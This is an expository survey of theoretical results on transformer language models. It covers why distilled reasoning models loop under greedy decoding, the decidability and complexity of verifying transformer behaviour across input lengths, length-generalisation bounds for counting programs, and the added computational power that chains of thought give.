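Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and under greedy decoding many of them get stuck repeating the same text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models on AIME competition problems. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Some of the models were distilled, meaning that they were trained on text written by a larger model, called the teacher. At temperature zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and its 32-billion-parameter counterpart looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%.

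A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. One such error gives steps that are easy to learn a higher probability than useful ones. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to restate the problem with probability 0.3. If the student can't tell the right step from four alternatives, it does best in training by giving each of the five a probability of 0.14. Restating the problem still has probability 0.3, which is now the highest, so greedy decoding restates it, returns to the same point, and restates it again.

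They reproduced loops with small transformers trained to find paths in a star graph, in which several separate paths lead out from a central node. The model has to reach the end of one particular path. If it takes a wrong path, it follows that path to the end, returns to the start and tries again. In one version with ten paths, the training walks took the right path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding. The trained model reached the goal 15.0% of the time under greedy decoding, but 79.8% at temperature 1.

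Pipis and colleagues suggest an explanation for this gap. At first the student can't distinguish the ten paths. After it tries a wrong path, it can recognise that path from the text and gives it the correct probability of 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so the path that just failed has the highest probability. On average, the most visited path in a greedy walk was taken about 17 times.

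These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Pipis and colleagues retrained the small models after learning of an error in how training handled padding. The link to real reasoning models is less certain, because nobody can list all the possible next steps in a mathematical argument. They did find some direct evidence by sampling 50 continuations each from the student and the teacher at temperature 0.7, starting from a point where OpenThinker3-1.5B had begun to loop. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's.

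Raising the temperature breaks many loops but does not change the learned probabilities. In another version of the star-graph task, the model's walks at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect student.

### Long contexts that must lead to the same token

A loop makes successive contexts more and more alike. Several theorems show that a transformer eventually has to treat such contexts the same way.

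In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a text of n tokens with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. They prove that the final vectors for the two texts become arbitrarily close as n grows, assuming softmax attention and positional information that fades to zero with distance.

If an attention head reads one 0 followed by n ones and averages them with equal weight, its output is n/(n + 1), which still encodes n in exact arithmetic. In BF16, a 16-bit format, numbers just below 1 are 1/256 apart, so the output rounds to exactly 1 from n = 511 onwards. If the model has no other way of tracking n, it must choose the same next token after 511 ones as after 5,000. In FP32, the output doesn't round to 1 until there are about 34 million ones.

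In exact arithmetic, two vectors that are close but not identical can lead to different tokens if they lie on opposite sides of the boundary where those tokens score equally. The theorem therefore guarantees the same token only where rounding makes the vectors identical or where the margin is large compared with the distance between them.

Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero. It began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. A hint to check carefully helped a lot, so the model could evidently still recover the zero at those lengths.

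Most current open models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The effect of position on an attention score therefore oscillates with distance instead of fading. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that with RoPE, if a prompt consists of a question, a statement repeated N times, and a fixed ending, the final vector converges to a limit as N grows.

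The proof goes layer by layer. In the first layer, every copy of the statement has the same keys and values, and each attention score is a sum of finitely many sine waves in the distance between tokens. The average of such waves over a long stretch approaches a limit, so the output of each attention head does too. Late copies of the statement are therefore almost identical when they enter the next layer, where the same argument applies.

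The theorem assumes that RoPE is the only source of positional information, that all vectors stay bounded, and that the context window is infinite. It makes no assumption about rounding. If exactly one token has the highest logit in the limit, greedy decoding chooses that token for every sufficiently large N. So if the prompt lists N ones and asks whether N is even, the first token of the answer is the same for all large enough N, even or odd. The theorem does not cover a model that first writes one letter per bit, as in the running parity example, because the text after the repetitions grows with N.

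Hu and colleagues used the limit to predict whether repeating a claim would change a model's answer. On six models with up to 7 billion parameters, the predictions for 1,000 repetitions were right in 80% to 86% of cases on average, depending on whether the original answer and the repeated one were correct.

The same theorem can show that a greedy loop is permanent. A looping text consists of a prompt, N copies of a unit and the beginning of the next copy, which is the form the theorem requires, so the logits at each position of the unit converge as N grows. Suppose that at every position, the token that continues the loop has a strictly higher limiting logit than any other token. Then after some number of repetitions it always has the highest logit, and a model that has looped that long never stops. But the theorem doesn't give that number, so observing 200 repetitions can't confirm that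 a model has reached it.

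## Which questions about all inputs and all lengths can be decided

For many kinds of transformer, no algorithm can always correctly decide whether a given network has a given property for prompts of every length. For other kinds, such an algorithm exists but can take far too long to run. Bounding a network's behaviour on one set of prompts at a time can't cover every length.

### The question behind most specifications

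The simplest question of this kind is whether there is a prompt, of any length, after which greedy decoding picks the token v. Theorists usually study this question for a transformer that accepts or rejects its input. They then ask whether the transformer accepts at least one input, which Sälzer and colleagues call the satisfiability problem. Other papers ask whether it accepts none and call that the emptiness problem.

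The question about v is the same problem. Suppose a transformer accepts an input when it outputs a positive number. If we use that number as the logit of v, give every other token a logit of 0, and break ties against v, then greedy decoding picks v on exactly the accepted inputs.

Claims of the form "the model never does X" also reduce to the question of whether a transformer accepts any input. In an example from Sälzer and colleagues, a transformer should accept an input only if every key in it is directly followed by a permitted value. A verifier can add a component that detects keys without such a value, so that the enlarged network accepts exactly those inputs that the original accepts and that contain such a key. The original meets the specification exactly when the enlarged network accepts nothing.

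Deciding whether two networks accept the same inputs (equivalence) is at least as hard as deciding whether one network accepts any input, because one of the two can be a network that accepts nothing. So if no algorithm can decide whether transformers in some class accept any input, none can decide equivalence for that class, or check any other specification that includes this question as a special case.

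### Four levels of difficulty

Complexity theory measures the effort of solving a problem against the size of the question, which here is mainly the size of the network.

- **NP** contains the problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer.
- **NEXPTIME** is the same with exponential time for the check, so the solution itself can be exponentially long.
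- **EXPSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory. The hardest of them probably need doubly exponential time. For a question of size 20, 2^20 is about a million, while 2^(2^20) has more than 315,000 digits.
- **Undecidable** problems stay out of reach however much time and memory an algorithm may use.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. NEXPTIME-complete and EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have no fast algorithms, but nobody has proved this for NP-complete problems.

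Sälzer and colleagues proved the following results about satisfiability. Their networks are encoders, in which every position can attend to every other.

| Transformer | Prompt length | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, exact arithmetic, expressive position encoding | any | undecidable |
| The same, with about log n bits per number for n tokens | any | undecidable |
| Any computable class that includes the first row | at most n, with n in unary | NP-complete |
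| Any computable class that includes the first row | at most n, with n in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed-width arithmetic, periodic position encoding | any | in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed-width arithmetic, any position encoding | any | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

The number 1,000 takes a thousand strokes in unary notation and ten digits in binary. The search for a prompt is the same in both cases, but the question is much shorter in binary, so the same amount of work is exponentially larger as a function of the question's length.

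A finite context window makes questions about the next token decidable by trying every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 256,000, the number of prompts has about 1.2 million digits.

The result in the fifth row doesn't need a length limit. If every number has b bits, a sufficiently long input always contains a stretch that can be cut out without changing the output. The length of the cut is a multiple of the positional encoding's period, so the remaining tokens keep their position vectors. Repeated cuts shorten any accepted input to at most exponential length, so an algorithm can decide whether the transformer accepts anything by checking only inputs up to that length.

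The fifth row has no matching lower bound. The hardness proof for the last row needs networks that reject inputs above a certain length. A network with a periodic encoding would seem to need an exponentially long period to do this, and the period counts towards its size.

### Why the question can be undecidable

The undecidability proof uses a tiling problem. There is a finite set of tile types, with rules for which types may be horizontal or vertical neighbours. The tiles form a triangle, with one tile in row 0, two in row 1, and so on. The problem is to decide whether a triangle of some size obeys all the rules, starts with a given tile and ends with another. No algorithm can do this, essentially because successive rows can record successive states of a Turing machine, so that a finished tiling exists only if the machine halts.

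A text can list the tiles row by row:

| Row | Positions in the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |

If the tile at position k is in row i, its neighbour in the same row is at position k + 1 and its neighbour in the next row is at position k + i + 1. For example, position 4 is in row 2, so its neighbour in the next row is at position 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

Sälzer and colleagues build a four-layer transformer that checks such a text. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from the position encoding. In the third layer, three attention heads fetch the previous tile, the next tile and the tile in the next row, and the feed-forward part checks the rules. The fourth layer gathers the results at the last position. The transformer accepts exactly the correct tilings, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also solve the tiling problem.

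Hard attention matters here because a head has to read one exact position in a text of any length. Restricting the transformer to logarithmic precision doesn't help a verifier, since about log n bits are enough to write down a position in a text of n tokens.

Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the same holds for softmax. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, a later paper, *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), proves undecidability for softmax transformers without position encoding if their numbers can have any finite number of bits.

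### Small transformers whose shortest input is enormous

Even when the question is decidable, the shortest input that violates a specification can be too long to find by testing. Bergsträßer and colleagues show this for unique hard attention, in which each position reads only the one other position with the highest score, or the leftmost or rightmost of these if several tie.

One of their examples is a program that such a transformer can carry out. It accepts only texts like

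0000a#0001b#0010a# … 1111b#

in which a four-bit counter goes up by one from block to block and neighbouring letters obey a list of rules. Each # attends to the nearest # before it and checks that its own counter is one higher. Each letter finds the previous letter in the same way. The shortest accepted text has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. With a 20-bit counter it would have about 23 million, although the transformer would only have to compare 20 pairs of bits.

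The full construction adds a second dimension by treating each run of the counter from its lowest to its highest value as one row. The cell above a block is then the most recent earlier block with the same counter value, which attention can also find. A small transformer can therefore check tilings with 2^n columns and any number of rows.

The rows can then record the run of a machine that counts in binary on 2^n cells, which takes at least 2^(2^n) steps. For n = 8, this means 256 cells and more than 10^77 rows. The size of the transformer grows only polynomially with n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols.

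Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that emptiness and equivalence are EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers. Both problems are decidable because a head with unique hard attention copies one vector instead of averaging many, so only finitely many values can occur in the network. An algorithm can therefore translate the network into a formula of linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "every b comes directly after an a". The formula is at most exponentially larger than the network, and known methods can test it for emptiness using memory polynomial in the formula's size.

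The same questions about finite automata can be answered in polynomial time. But an automaton that accepts the same texts as a transformer can be doubly exponentially larger, so converting the transformer to an automaton first doesn't help. Bergsträßer and colleagues call this property of transformers "succinctness".

Emptiness is easier to decide when attention can't select the most recent match. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and always breaks ties in favor of the leftmost one, the problem is in NEXPTIME.

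### Why the two bounds for fixed precision are compatible

The doubly exponential inputs exist even if all numbers are integers with a fixed number of bits. For fixed-width transformers with periodic positions, however, Sälzer and colleagues prove that an input of exponential length is always enough. The two results concern different models of attention:

| | Sälzer and colleagues (periodic positions) | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
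|---|---|---|
| Attention | softmax, or hard attention that averages over ties | hard attention that picks one of the tied positions |
| Information about order | a position encoding that repeats after p tokens | masks and the leftmost or rightmost rule |
| Shortest accepted input | at most exponential | can be doubly exponential |

If a thousand earlier # symbols match equally well, an averaging head gives each a weight of 1/1,000, and with enough ties the weight rounds to zero. The head also can't pick out the latest # by its position, because the positional encoding repeats. A head that uses the rightmost rule selects the latest # at any distance, and the large counters depend on this.

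Language models use softmax with a mask over later positions, a combination that neither model has. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) studies this combination with fixed precision and no position encoding. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that if such a transformer accepts any input, it accepts one of at most exponential length. The EXPSPACE result doesn't automatically apply to these transformers, because unique hard attention can do more than softmax at fixed precision.

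### Adding generation

So far the questions have been about a single forward pass. A model that generates text can use that text as memory. If the text can be arbitrarily long, transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that for every computer program, some transformer can run it in its chain of thought.

Earlier proofs that transformers are Turing-complete relied on hard attention. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (ICLR 2026), Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove it for softmax attention with argmax output. The usual approach simulates a Turing machine, which requires attention to find where the machine's head is. It isn't clear how softmax attention could do this, because it spreads its weight over many positions. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues instead simulate a counter machine, which has a few states and a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Counter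 machines can compute everything that Turing machines can.

Attention is well suited to tracking counters. Suppose the model writes U when it raises a counter and D when it lowers the counter. After U U D U D, the counter is 3 − 2 = 1. A head that weights all tokens equally can compare the number of U's with the number of D's, and the feed-forward part can use the result to choose the next step.

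Without position encodings, the result holds for inputs whose meaning doesn't depend on the order of the symbols, and for inputs that consist of one block per letter, such as aaabb. It doesn't hold for all inputs, because a transformer without position encodings can't recognise palindromes. With relative position encodings, which add a term to the attention score that depends on the two positions, the result covers every language that a Turing machine can recognise.

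The proof also multiplies attention scores by log n and lets feed-forward units jump from 0 to 1. In a text of n tokens, one extra U changes the average by about 1/n, so the precision must grow with n.

No algorithm can decide in general whether the greedy output ever contains v. For any program, there is a transformer that simulates it and writes v exactly when the program halts. Deciding whether v appears would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. If the simulated program is a universal machine, the problem is undecidable even for one fixed transformer with varying prompts. The rule-by-rule check on a trained model leads to the same conclusion for that model with its external string.

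Running the model until it outputs v can still refute a claim that it never does. This also works for a claim about all prompts. A program can run the first prompt for one step, then the first two prompts for two steps each, and so on. If any prompt leads to v, the program eventually finds it; if none does, the program runs forever without an answer. By contrast, a finished run proves a claim that the text ends for one prompt, but in general no finite run can refute that claim.

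With a fixed window, these questions are decidable in principle because greedy output must eventually stop or repeat. Fixed precision also limits a transformer, but the limit can be very high. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) constructs low-precision transformers that simulate a machine for up to a preset number of steps. Their depth grows only with the logarithm of that number, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles the depth. It is decidable whether such a model writes v within the limit, but a verifier may have no general method faster than running the model.

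### What hardness means for a single network

Undecidability is a property of an infinite family of questions. A question about one network has a definite answer, and the proof of that answer can be short. For example, the first section uses two weights of one half to prove that a token never appears after any prompt of any length.

If no algorithm can decide, for every transformer in a class, whether it ever picks v, then for any sound set of proof rules that a computer can check, the class contains a transformer that never picks v even though the rules can't prove it. If the rules could prove every such case, an algorithm could decide the question by searching for a proof and for a violating prompt at the same time, because it would always find one or the other. This doesn't show that any trained network is such a transformer.

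The hardness proofs use networks built to check tilings or run enormous counters, and training may rarely produce such networks. Sälzer and colleagues point out that their results don't rule out incomplete methods. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters and may therefore be easier to verify.

Experience with smaller networks gives some reason for optimism. Verifying a feed-forward network with a fixed number of inputs is NP-complete, yet there is an annual competition for tools that do it. However, those tools don't have to handle inputs of unlimited length.

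### Checking counting programs automatically

Another approach is to verify a program that describes what a transformer does. C-RASP (Counting RASP) is a small programming language designed for this purpose. A program is a list of rules, and each rule has a value at every position of the text. A rule can count the positions so far at which a condition held, compare such counts, or combine earlier rules with "and", "or" and "not". Yang and colleagues state that C-RASP programs recognise exactly the languages that softmax transformers recognise when they use fixed precision everywhere except inside attention.

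Balanced brackets need only four rules. Two count the opening and closing brackets, a third detects positions with more closing than opening brackets so far, and the last accepts if this has never happened and the two counts are equal. On the text [ ] ] [ the rules give:

| Symbol | Opening so far | Closing so far | Too many closing? | Accept here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| ] | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
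| ] | 1 | 2 | yes | no |
| [ | 2 | 2 | no | no |

The counts are equal at the end, but the program rejects the text because of the third position.

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026), Jiang, Hague and colleagues present what they describe as the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. It translates programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software in which every variable is an endless stream of values. A count becomes a variable that equals its previous value, plus one if the counted condition holds. Since texts are finite, the translation adds an end marker and fills the rest of the stream with a dummy symbol.

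Kind 2, an existing model checker for Lustre, then tries to prove a claim for every point in the stream. Suppose programs P and S read the same input. To show that P accepts only texts that S accepts, Kind 2 must prove that whenever the end marker arrives and P has just accepted, S has too. If S is a specification, a successful proof shows that every text P accepts, of any length, meets it. If the claim is false, Kind 2 can return a text that P accepts and S rejects.

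The experiments combine this check with a search for programs. The search makes random changes to a candidate program and favours versions that classify more example texts correctly. Kind 2 compares the candidate with a reference program, and any text on which they differ becomes a new example. In one task, the goal was to find a smaller program equivalent to the reference. It succeeded for 15 of 18 languages within a limit of 300 seconds, and these results are typical:

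| Language | Rounds | Search time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More a's than b's | 9 | 4.8 s | 19.9 s |
| Balanced brackets | 21 | 27.7 s | 41.7 s |
| Equal blocks of a's, b's and c's | 22 | 88.7 s | 42.4 s |
| Brackets nested at most 2 deep | 27 | 63.9 s | 90.8 s |
| Brackets nested at most 3 deep | 12 | none found | none found |

In a second task, the program had to fit labelled examples and accept only texts that a partial specification allows. The search succeeded for 11 of the 18 languages. It found no accurate program for parity, as expected, because C-RASP can't express parity.

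Emptiness is undecidable for C-RASP too, so Kind 2 can't settle every case. It settles many of these programs quickly, which shows that worst-case results can be a poor guide to how hard small, natural examples are. But these programs have only a few rules and describe simple patterns over a few symbols.

The larger gap is between the program and a trained network. Jiang and colleagues know of no method that extracts a C-RASP program from a trained transformer. Their search learns programs directly from examples, and the known translations start from idealised transformers. Even with a plausible program, someone would have to prove that the network agrees with it on every input, which is again an equivalence problem. Their verifier also doesn't handle chains of thought yet.

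### When correctness on short texts implies correctness on all texts

For programs of size at most c, let N(c) be the smallest length such that any two programs that disagree on some text also disagree on a text of at most N(c) symbols. Yang and colleagues call N(c) the length complexity. If a model and its specification both correspond to programs of size at most c and agree on every text of up to N(c) symbols, they agree on all texts, so testing those texts would be enough to prove them equivalent.

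This is only useful if an algorithm can compute N(c) or an upper bound on it. Chen, Ma and Li proved in 2025 that an algorithm can do so exactly when equivalence is decidable. Given a bound, an algorithm can decide equivalence by testing all texts up to that length. Conversely, an algorithm that decides equivalence can be used to compute N(c). There are finitely many pairs of programs of size at most c, so the algorithm can pick out the pairs that differ, find the shortest text on which each pair differs, and take the length of the longest of these texts.

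Chen, Ma and Li also found computable bounds for C-RASP programs with one layer and for a restricted class with two. Yang and colleagues proved that no computable bound exists for two-layer programs in general. The two results are consistent because the restricted class excludes conditions with constants, such as "at most four more opening than closing brackets".

Their proof shows that counting programs can check multiplication. The text

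xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

encodes 3 × 2 = 6, because it contains three x's, two y's and six z's. The capital letters are separate symbols that help with the checking. At every y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, and at every Y, the z's and Z's must be equal in number. So each block of z's has exactly as many symbols as there are x's, and the number of blocks is the number of y's. Addition only requires comparing counts.

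With these pieces, a program can accept exactly the texts that encode a solution in natural numbers to a given polynomial equation. Deciding whether such an equation has a solution is Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable. Therefore emptiness and equivalence are undecidable for C-RASP, and N(c) grows faster than any computable function. The same is true of two-layer softmax transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention.

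If attention rounds too, a transformer can count only up to a threshold, and a computable bound exists. Yang and colleagues prove that the bound is exponential in the size of the program and can't be much lower in the worst case. For instance, one layer with p bits of precision can accept the texts with at least 2^p a's. On every text with fewer than 2^p symbols, this transformer behaves like one that rejects everything. With p = 32, testing would reveal the difference only on texts of more than four billion symbols.

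For transformers, the bound on input length is exponential in a polynomial of the precision, width and depth. Even if it were only 2 to the power of the width, a model with vectors of 4,096 entries would need tests on inputs whose length is a number with more than 1,200 digits. With this bound, tests can prove a property of a trained network of this type, but only if the network is tiny.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for one-layer programs and for programs that count only up to a threshold, any two different programs disagree on some text with a short compressed description. The compression writes repeated blocks as powers, so a million a's followed by a b becomes a^1000000 b. Testing only texts with short descriptions reduces the number to check from doubly exponential to exponential, although each text can still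 be exponentially long.

The result may also explain a puzzle about training. Consider texts with an even number of a's and at most k a's. A C-RASP program can recognise them for any k, so theory predicts that a transformer can learn the rule from short texts and apply it to longer ones. In experiments, transformers fail to do this even for k = 50. Zetzsche and colleagues show that a number of examples exponential in k is enough for this task, while a number polynomial in k is enough for recognising texts with more than k a's. In their experiments, transformers generalise much better on the second task. But both bounds are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the first task needs exponentially many examples.

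*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives further bounds for fixed-precision transformers with any number of layers. It leaves open whether some natural class between fixed-precision transformers and full C-RASP also has usable bounds.

In practice, a transformer's success at moderate lengths is weak evidence that it will succeed at much longer ones. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers trained on texts of up to 50 symbols still worked at 150, and others trained on up to 40 still worked at 500, but performance always fell at some length. In another experiment, models with up to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but failed at 20 digits.

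There is also a positive theorem about training, but it assumes an idealised learner. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes this learner as a sequence of transformers, trained on longer and longer texts, that converges to one algorithm if C-RASP can express the task. Jiang and colleagues extend this guarantee to their softmax transformers with chains of thought. From some training length onwards, the learner's model is correct on inputs of every length, but the theorem doesn't give that training length. For C-RASP in general, no algorithm can compute it from the size of the program.

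## What can be proved about chains of thought

A transformer can solve more problems if it writes a chain of thought before it answers. Theorists can prove this because a single forward pass does only a limited number of sequential steps, and each generated token adds more.

### One forward pass as a shallow circuit

A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level work simultaneously, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another. Each circuit handles inputs of one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every length n. The class TC0 contains the problems that such families solve with constant depth and a number of gates polynomial in n. The circuits use NOT gates, along with AND, OR and majority gates that can read any number of inputs. A majority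 gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count.

Counting lets a shallow circuit solve some problems that look sequential. To find whether the number of ones in n bits is odd, a circuit can test for every k at the same time whether there are at least k ones. Each test uses a majority gate with some constant inputs added. For each odd k, the circuit then takes the AND of "at least k" and "not at least k + 1", and it takes the OR of the results. Four levels of gates are enough for any n.

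William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one forward pass is in TC0 if the model has a fixed number of layers and uses about log n bits per number for a prompt of n tokens. The sums, products and divisions in a layer all have constant-depth circuits at this precision, so a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper. If the number of bits is constant, attention can't count over long texts, and one pass falls into AC0, a smaller class that has no majority gates and provably can't compute parity.

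Greedy decoding adds an argmax to the circuit, while sampling adds a comparison between a random number and the running totals of the probabilities. Both additions are shallow, so computing a single token stays within the same complexity class under either rule.

Each layer in a forward pass reads only the layer below it. The top layer's result at one position can reach the bottom layer at a later position only as a token the model has written. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can therefore do about L · T layer computations in sequence, compared with L for a single pass. This helps only if the tokens carry new information. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that filler tokens fixed in advance allow more computation in parallel but no more steps in sequence, because the model can process all of them in one pass.

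### How chain length limits what a model can solve

A transformer that writes a chain of logarithmic length still computes only functions in TC0 if its vocabulary has a fixed size V. There are only polynomially many possible chains of c · log2 n tokens, namely n^(c · log2 V). A circuit can run the model on the prompt followed by each chain, all in parallel, and check whether each token has the highest logit at its step. Exactly one chain passes under greedy decoding, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. The circuit is very large, but its depth is constant. The same construction works for sampling if the circuit draws the random numbers first, because only one chain is consistent with them.

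For longer chains, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) restates another theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal. If a Turing machine solves a problem in r(n) steps, some transformer solves it with a chain whose length is proportional to r(n). Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a chain of r(n) tokens in about r(n)² + n² steps, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound is quadratic because each new token attends to all earlier ones.

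| Chain length | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| Constant or logarithmic | only problems in TC0 |
| Linear | everything a Turing machine can do in linear time, and nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| Polynomial | exactly those that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

The last two rows assume hard attention that averages over ties, precision that grows with the logarithm of the whole text's length, and a flexible form of layer normalisation.

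The theorem also implies, without any conjecture, that chains help with some problems. A Turing machine can simulate one forward pass in about n² steps. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in about n². A transformer can solve these with a chain of about n³ tokens but not in a single pass. This argument uses the total work in a pass, not its depth, and it doesn't identify any natural problem that requires a chain. Some proofs about natural problems do rely on a conjecture. For example, a single pass at this precision can't always work out the combined result of many reorderings of five objects if TC0 differs from NC1, a class that contains it.

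### More tokens solve more problems

Le and colleagues prove that, for any well-behaved r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, transformers can solve strictly more problems with chains of length r(n)^(1+ε) than with chains of length r(n). For example, they can solve more problems with n^1.01 tokens than with n tokens, up to constant factors.

The proof assumes that chains of length n can solve everything that chains of length n² can, then derives a contradiction by padding. If a problem needs m³ tokens on a prompt of length m, adding m^1.5 stars gives a padded prompt whose length N is about m^1.5, so m³ is about N². By assumption, about N tokens are then enough for the padded problem. A transformer can therefore solve the original problem by writing the stars itself and continuing from there. For long prompts this takes fewer than m² tokens, which contradicts the premise that the problem needs m³.

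So n³ tokens would add nothing to n² either. Repeating the argument raises the exponent from 3 to 5 and then to 9, so chains of length n would solve everything that chains of length n^9 can. But a Turing machine can simulate chains of length n in n³ steps, while chains of length n^9 can simulate any Turing machine that runs for n^9 steps. This contradicts the time hierarchy theorem. Most of the paper's work is in building transformers that ignore or write the stars when necessary.

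The theorem doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, but it requires deterministic decoding, because it defines each new token as a function of the text so far. Under sampling, the same proof would need a time hierarchy theorem for randomised machines, and Le and colleagues note that there has been only partial progress on one. They also leave open whether the hierarchy extends to chains shorter than the prompt.

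Lower bounds for specific problems are harder to prove. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), as cited by He and colleagues, proved that a transformer with unique hard attention needs a chain of at least linear length to compute parity. Writing the running parity takes n tokens, so this bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. But the bound depends on the attention rule, since a TC0 circuit computes parity without any chain. For softmax attention with logarithmic precision, He and colleagues only conjecture a lower bound of about n / log n tokens for multiplying permutations.

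### The ceiling of a task

These results describe what some transformer can do with a chain of a given length. He and colleagues instead ask what a particular trained model can do without its chain. They define a task as a target answer for every input, together with a distribution over inputs. The task's ceiling is the highest accuracy that any randomised circuit of depth at most d and size at most n^s can reach on inputs of length n. The values of d and s must be fixed first, because at any single length a large enough circuit can store every answer.

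Any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is itself a shallow circuit, as in the proof about restrictive grammars, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. He and colleagues use this fact in three places.

The first result is called necessity. Suppose a model writes its chain, and someone then replaces it with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler tokens or a copy of the question. The model may have used thousands of passes to write the chain, but they no longer affect the answer, which depends only on one shallow step that produces the replacement and one forward pass that reads it. The accuracy is therefore at most the ceiling, however the model was trained.

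The depth theorem is about imitating the chain. Let η be the average total variation distance between the chains of the model and those of a shallow imitator, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Then

model's accuracy − ceiling ≤ η

In the proof, the model answers from the imitator's chain instead of its own. This changes its accuracy by at most η, and by the necessity theorem the resulting accuracy is below the ceiling. Under greedy decoding, the model writes one chain per prompt, so η is the probability that the imitator fails to write exactly that chain. If a model is always right on a task with a ceiling of 1/60, a shallow circuit can reproduce its greedy chain with probability at most 1/60.

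The locality theorem states that a shallow circuit can read the answer from the prompt and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the model itself reads the answer in one forward pass. All the serial work beyond that pass therefore happens while the model writes the chain. The theorem assumes a constant number of answer tokens, because a long answer would need more passes.

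All three theorems hold for sampling and for greedy decoding, which is the special case without random bits. None of them depends on a conjecture. But they are useful for a task only if its ceiling is known to be below the model's accuracy, and the proof of this for the paper's main example does depend on a conjecture.

### Multiplying permutations

A permutation rearranges a fixed number of objects. Multiplying permutations means doing one after the other, and the result can depend on the order. For example, moving the first letter of ABCDE behind the next two gives BCADE, and then moving the third letter behind the last two gives BCDEA. Making the same two moves in the opposite order gives BDAEC.

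The main example in *Ceiling of a Task* uses the group A5, which consists of the 60 even permutations of five objects (those made by an even number of swaps). The model receives n random elements of A5 and has to output their product. In its chain of thought, it writes the running product after each element, so every step multiplies two permutations. This takes n tokens and always gives the right answer.

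A parallel circuit can multiply neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. Eight elements need three rounds and a million need 20. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. Barrington proved in 1989 that the A5 problem is as hard as any problem in NC1. If a shallow circuit could always solve it, TC0 would therefore equal NC1, which most researchers consider unlikely.

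That only shows that a shallow circuit must fail on some inputs. To bound the ceiling, He and colleagues prove that a circuit that beats guessing even slightly on random inputs could be turned into one that is right on all of them. For an input g1, g2, g3, they draw random elements h0 to h3 and form the disguised input

(h0⁻¹ g1 h1), (h1⁻¹ g2 h2), (h2⁻¹ g3 h3)

Each disguised input is completely random. In its product, every h in the middle cancels with its inverse, leaving h0⁻¹ (g1 g2 g3) h3. Removing h0 and h3 from the old circuit's answer gives an estimate of the original product. The new circuit does this for many disguises in parallel and compares the frequencies of the estimates to the pattern of errors that the old circuit is known to make. Only the correct product fits the pattern, because A5 can't be decomposed into smaller groups.

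So if TC0 differs from NC1, the ceiling for random A5 inputs is 1/60 plus a term that vanishes as n grows. (The exact statement assumes that shallow circuits fail at every large length, which is slightly stronger than the usual conjecture.) Other groups have different ceilings:

| Group | Guessing | Best accuracy from counting alone | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |
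| A4 × Z5 (60 elements) | 1/60 | 1/4 | 1 |
| All 120 permutations of five objects | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

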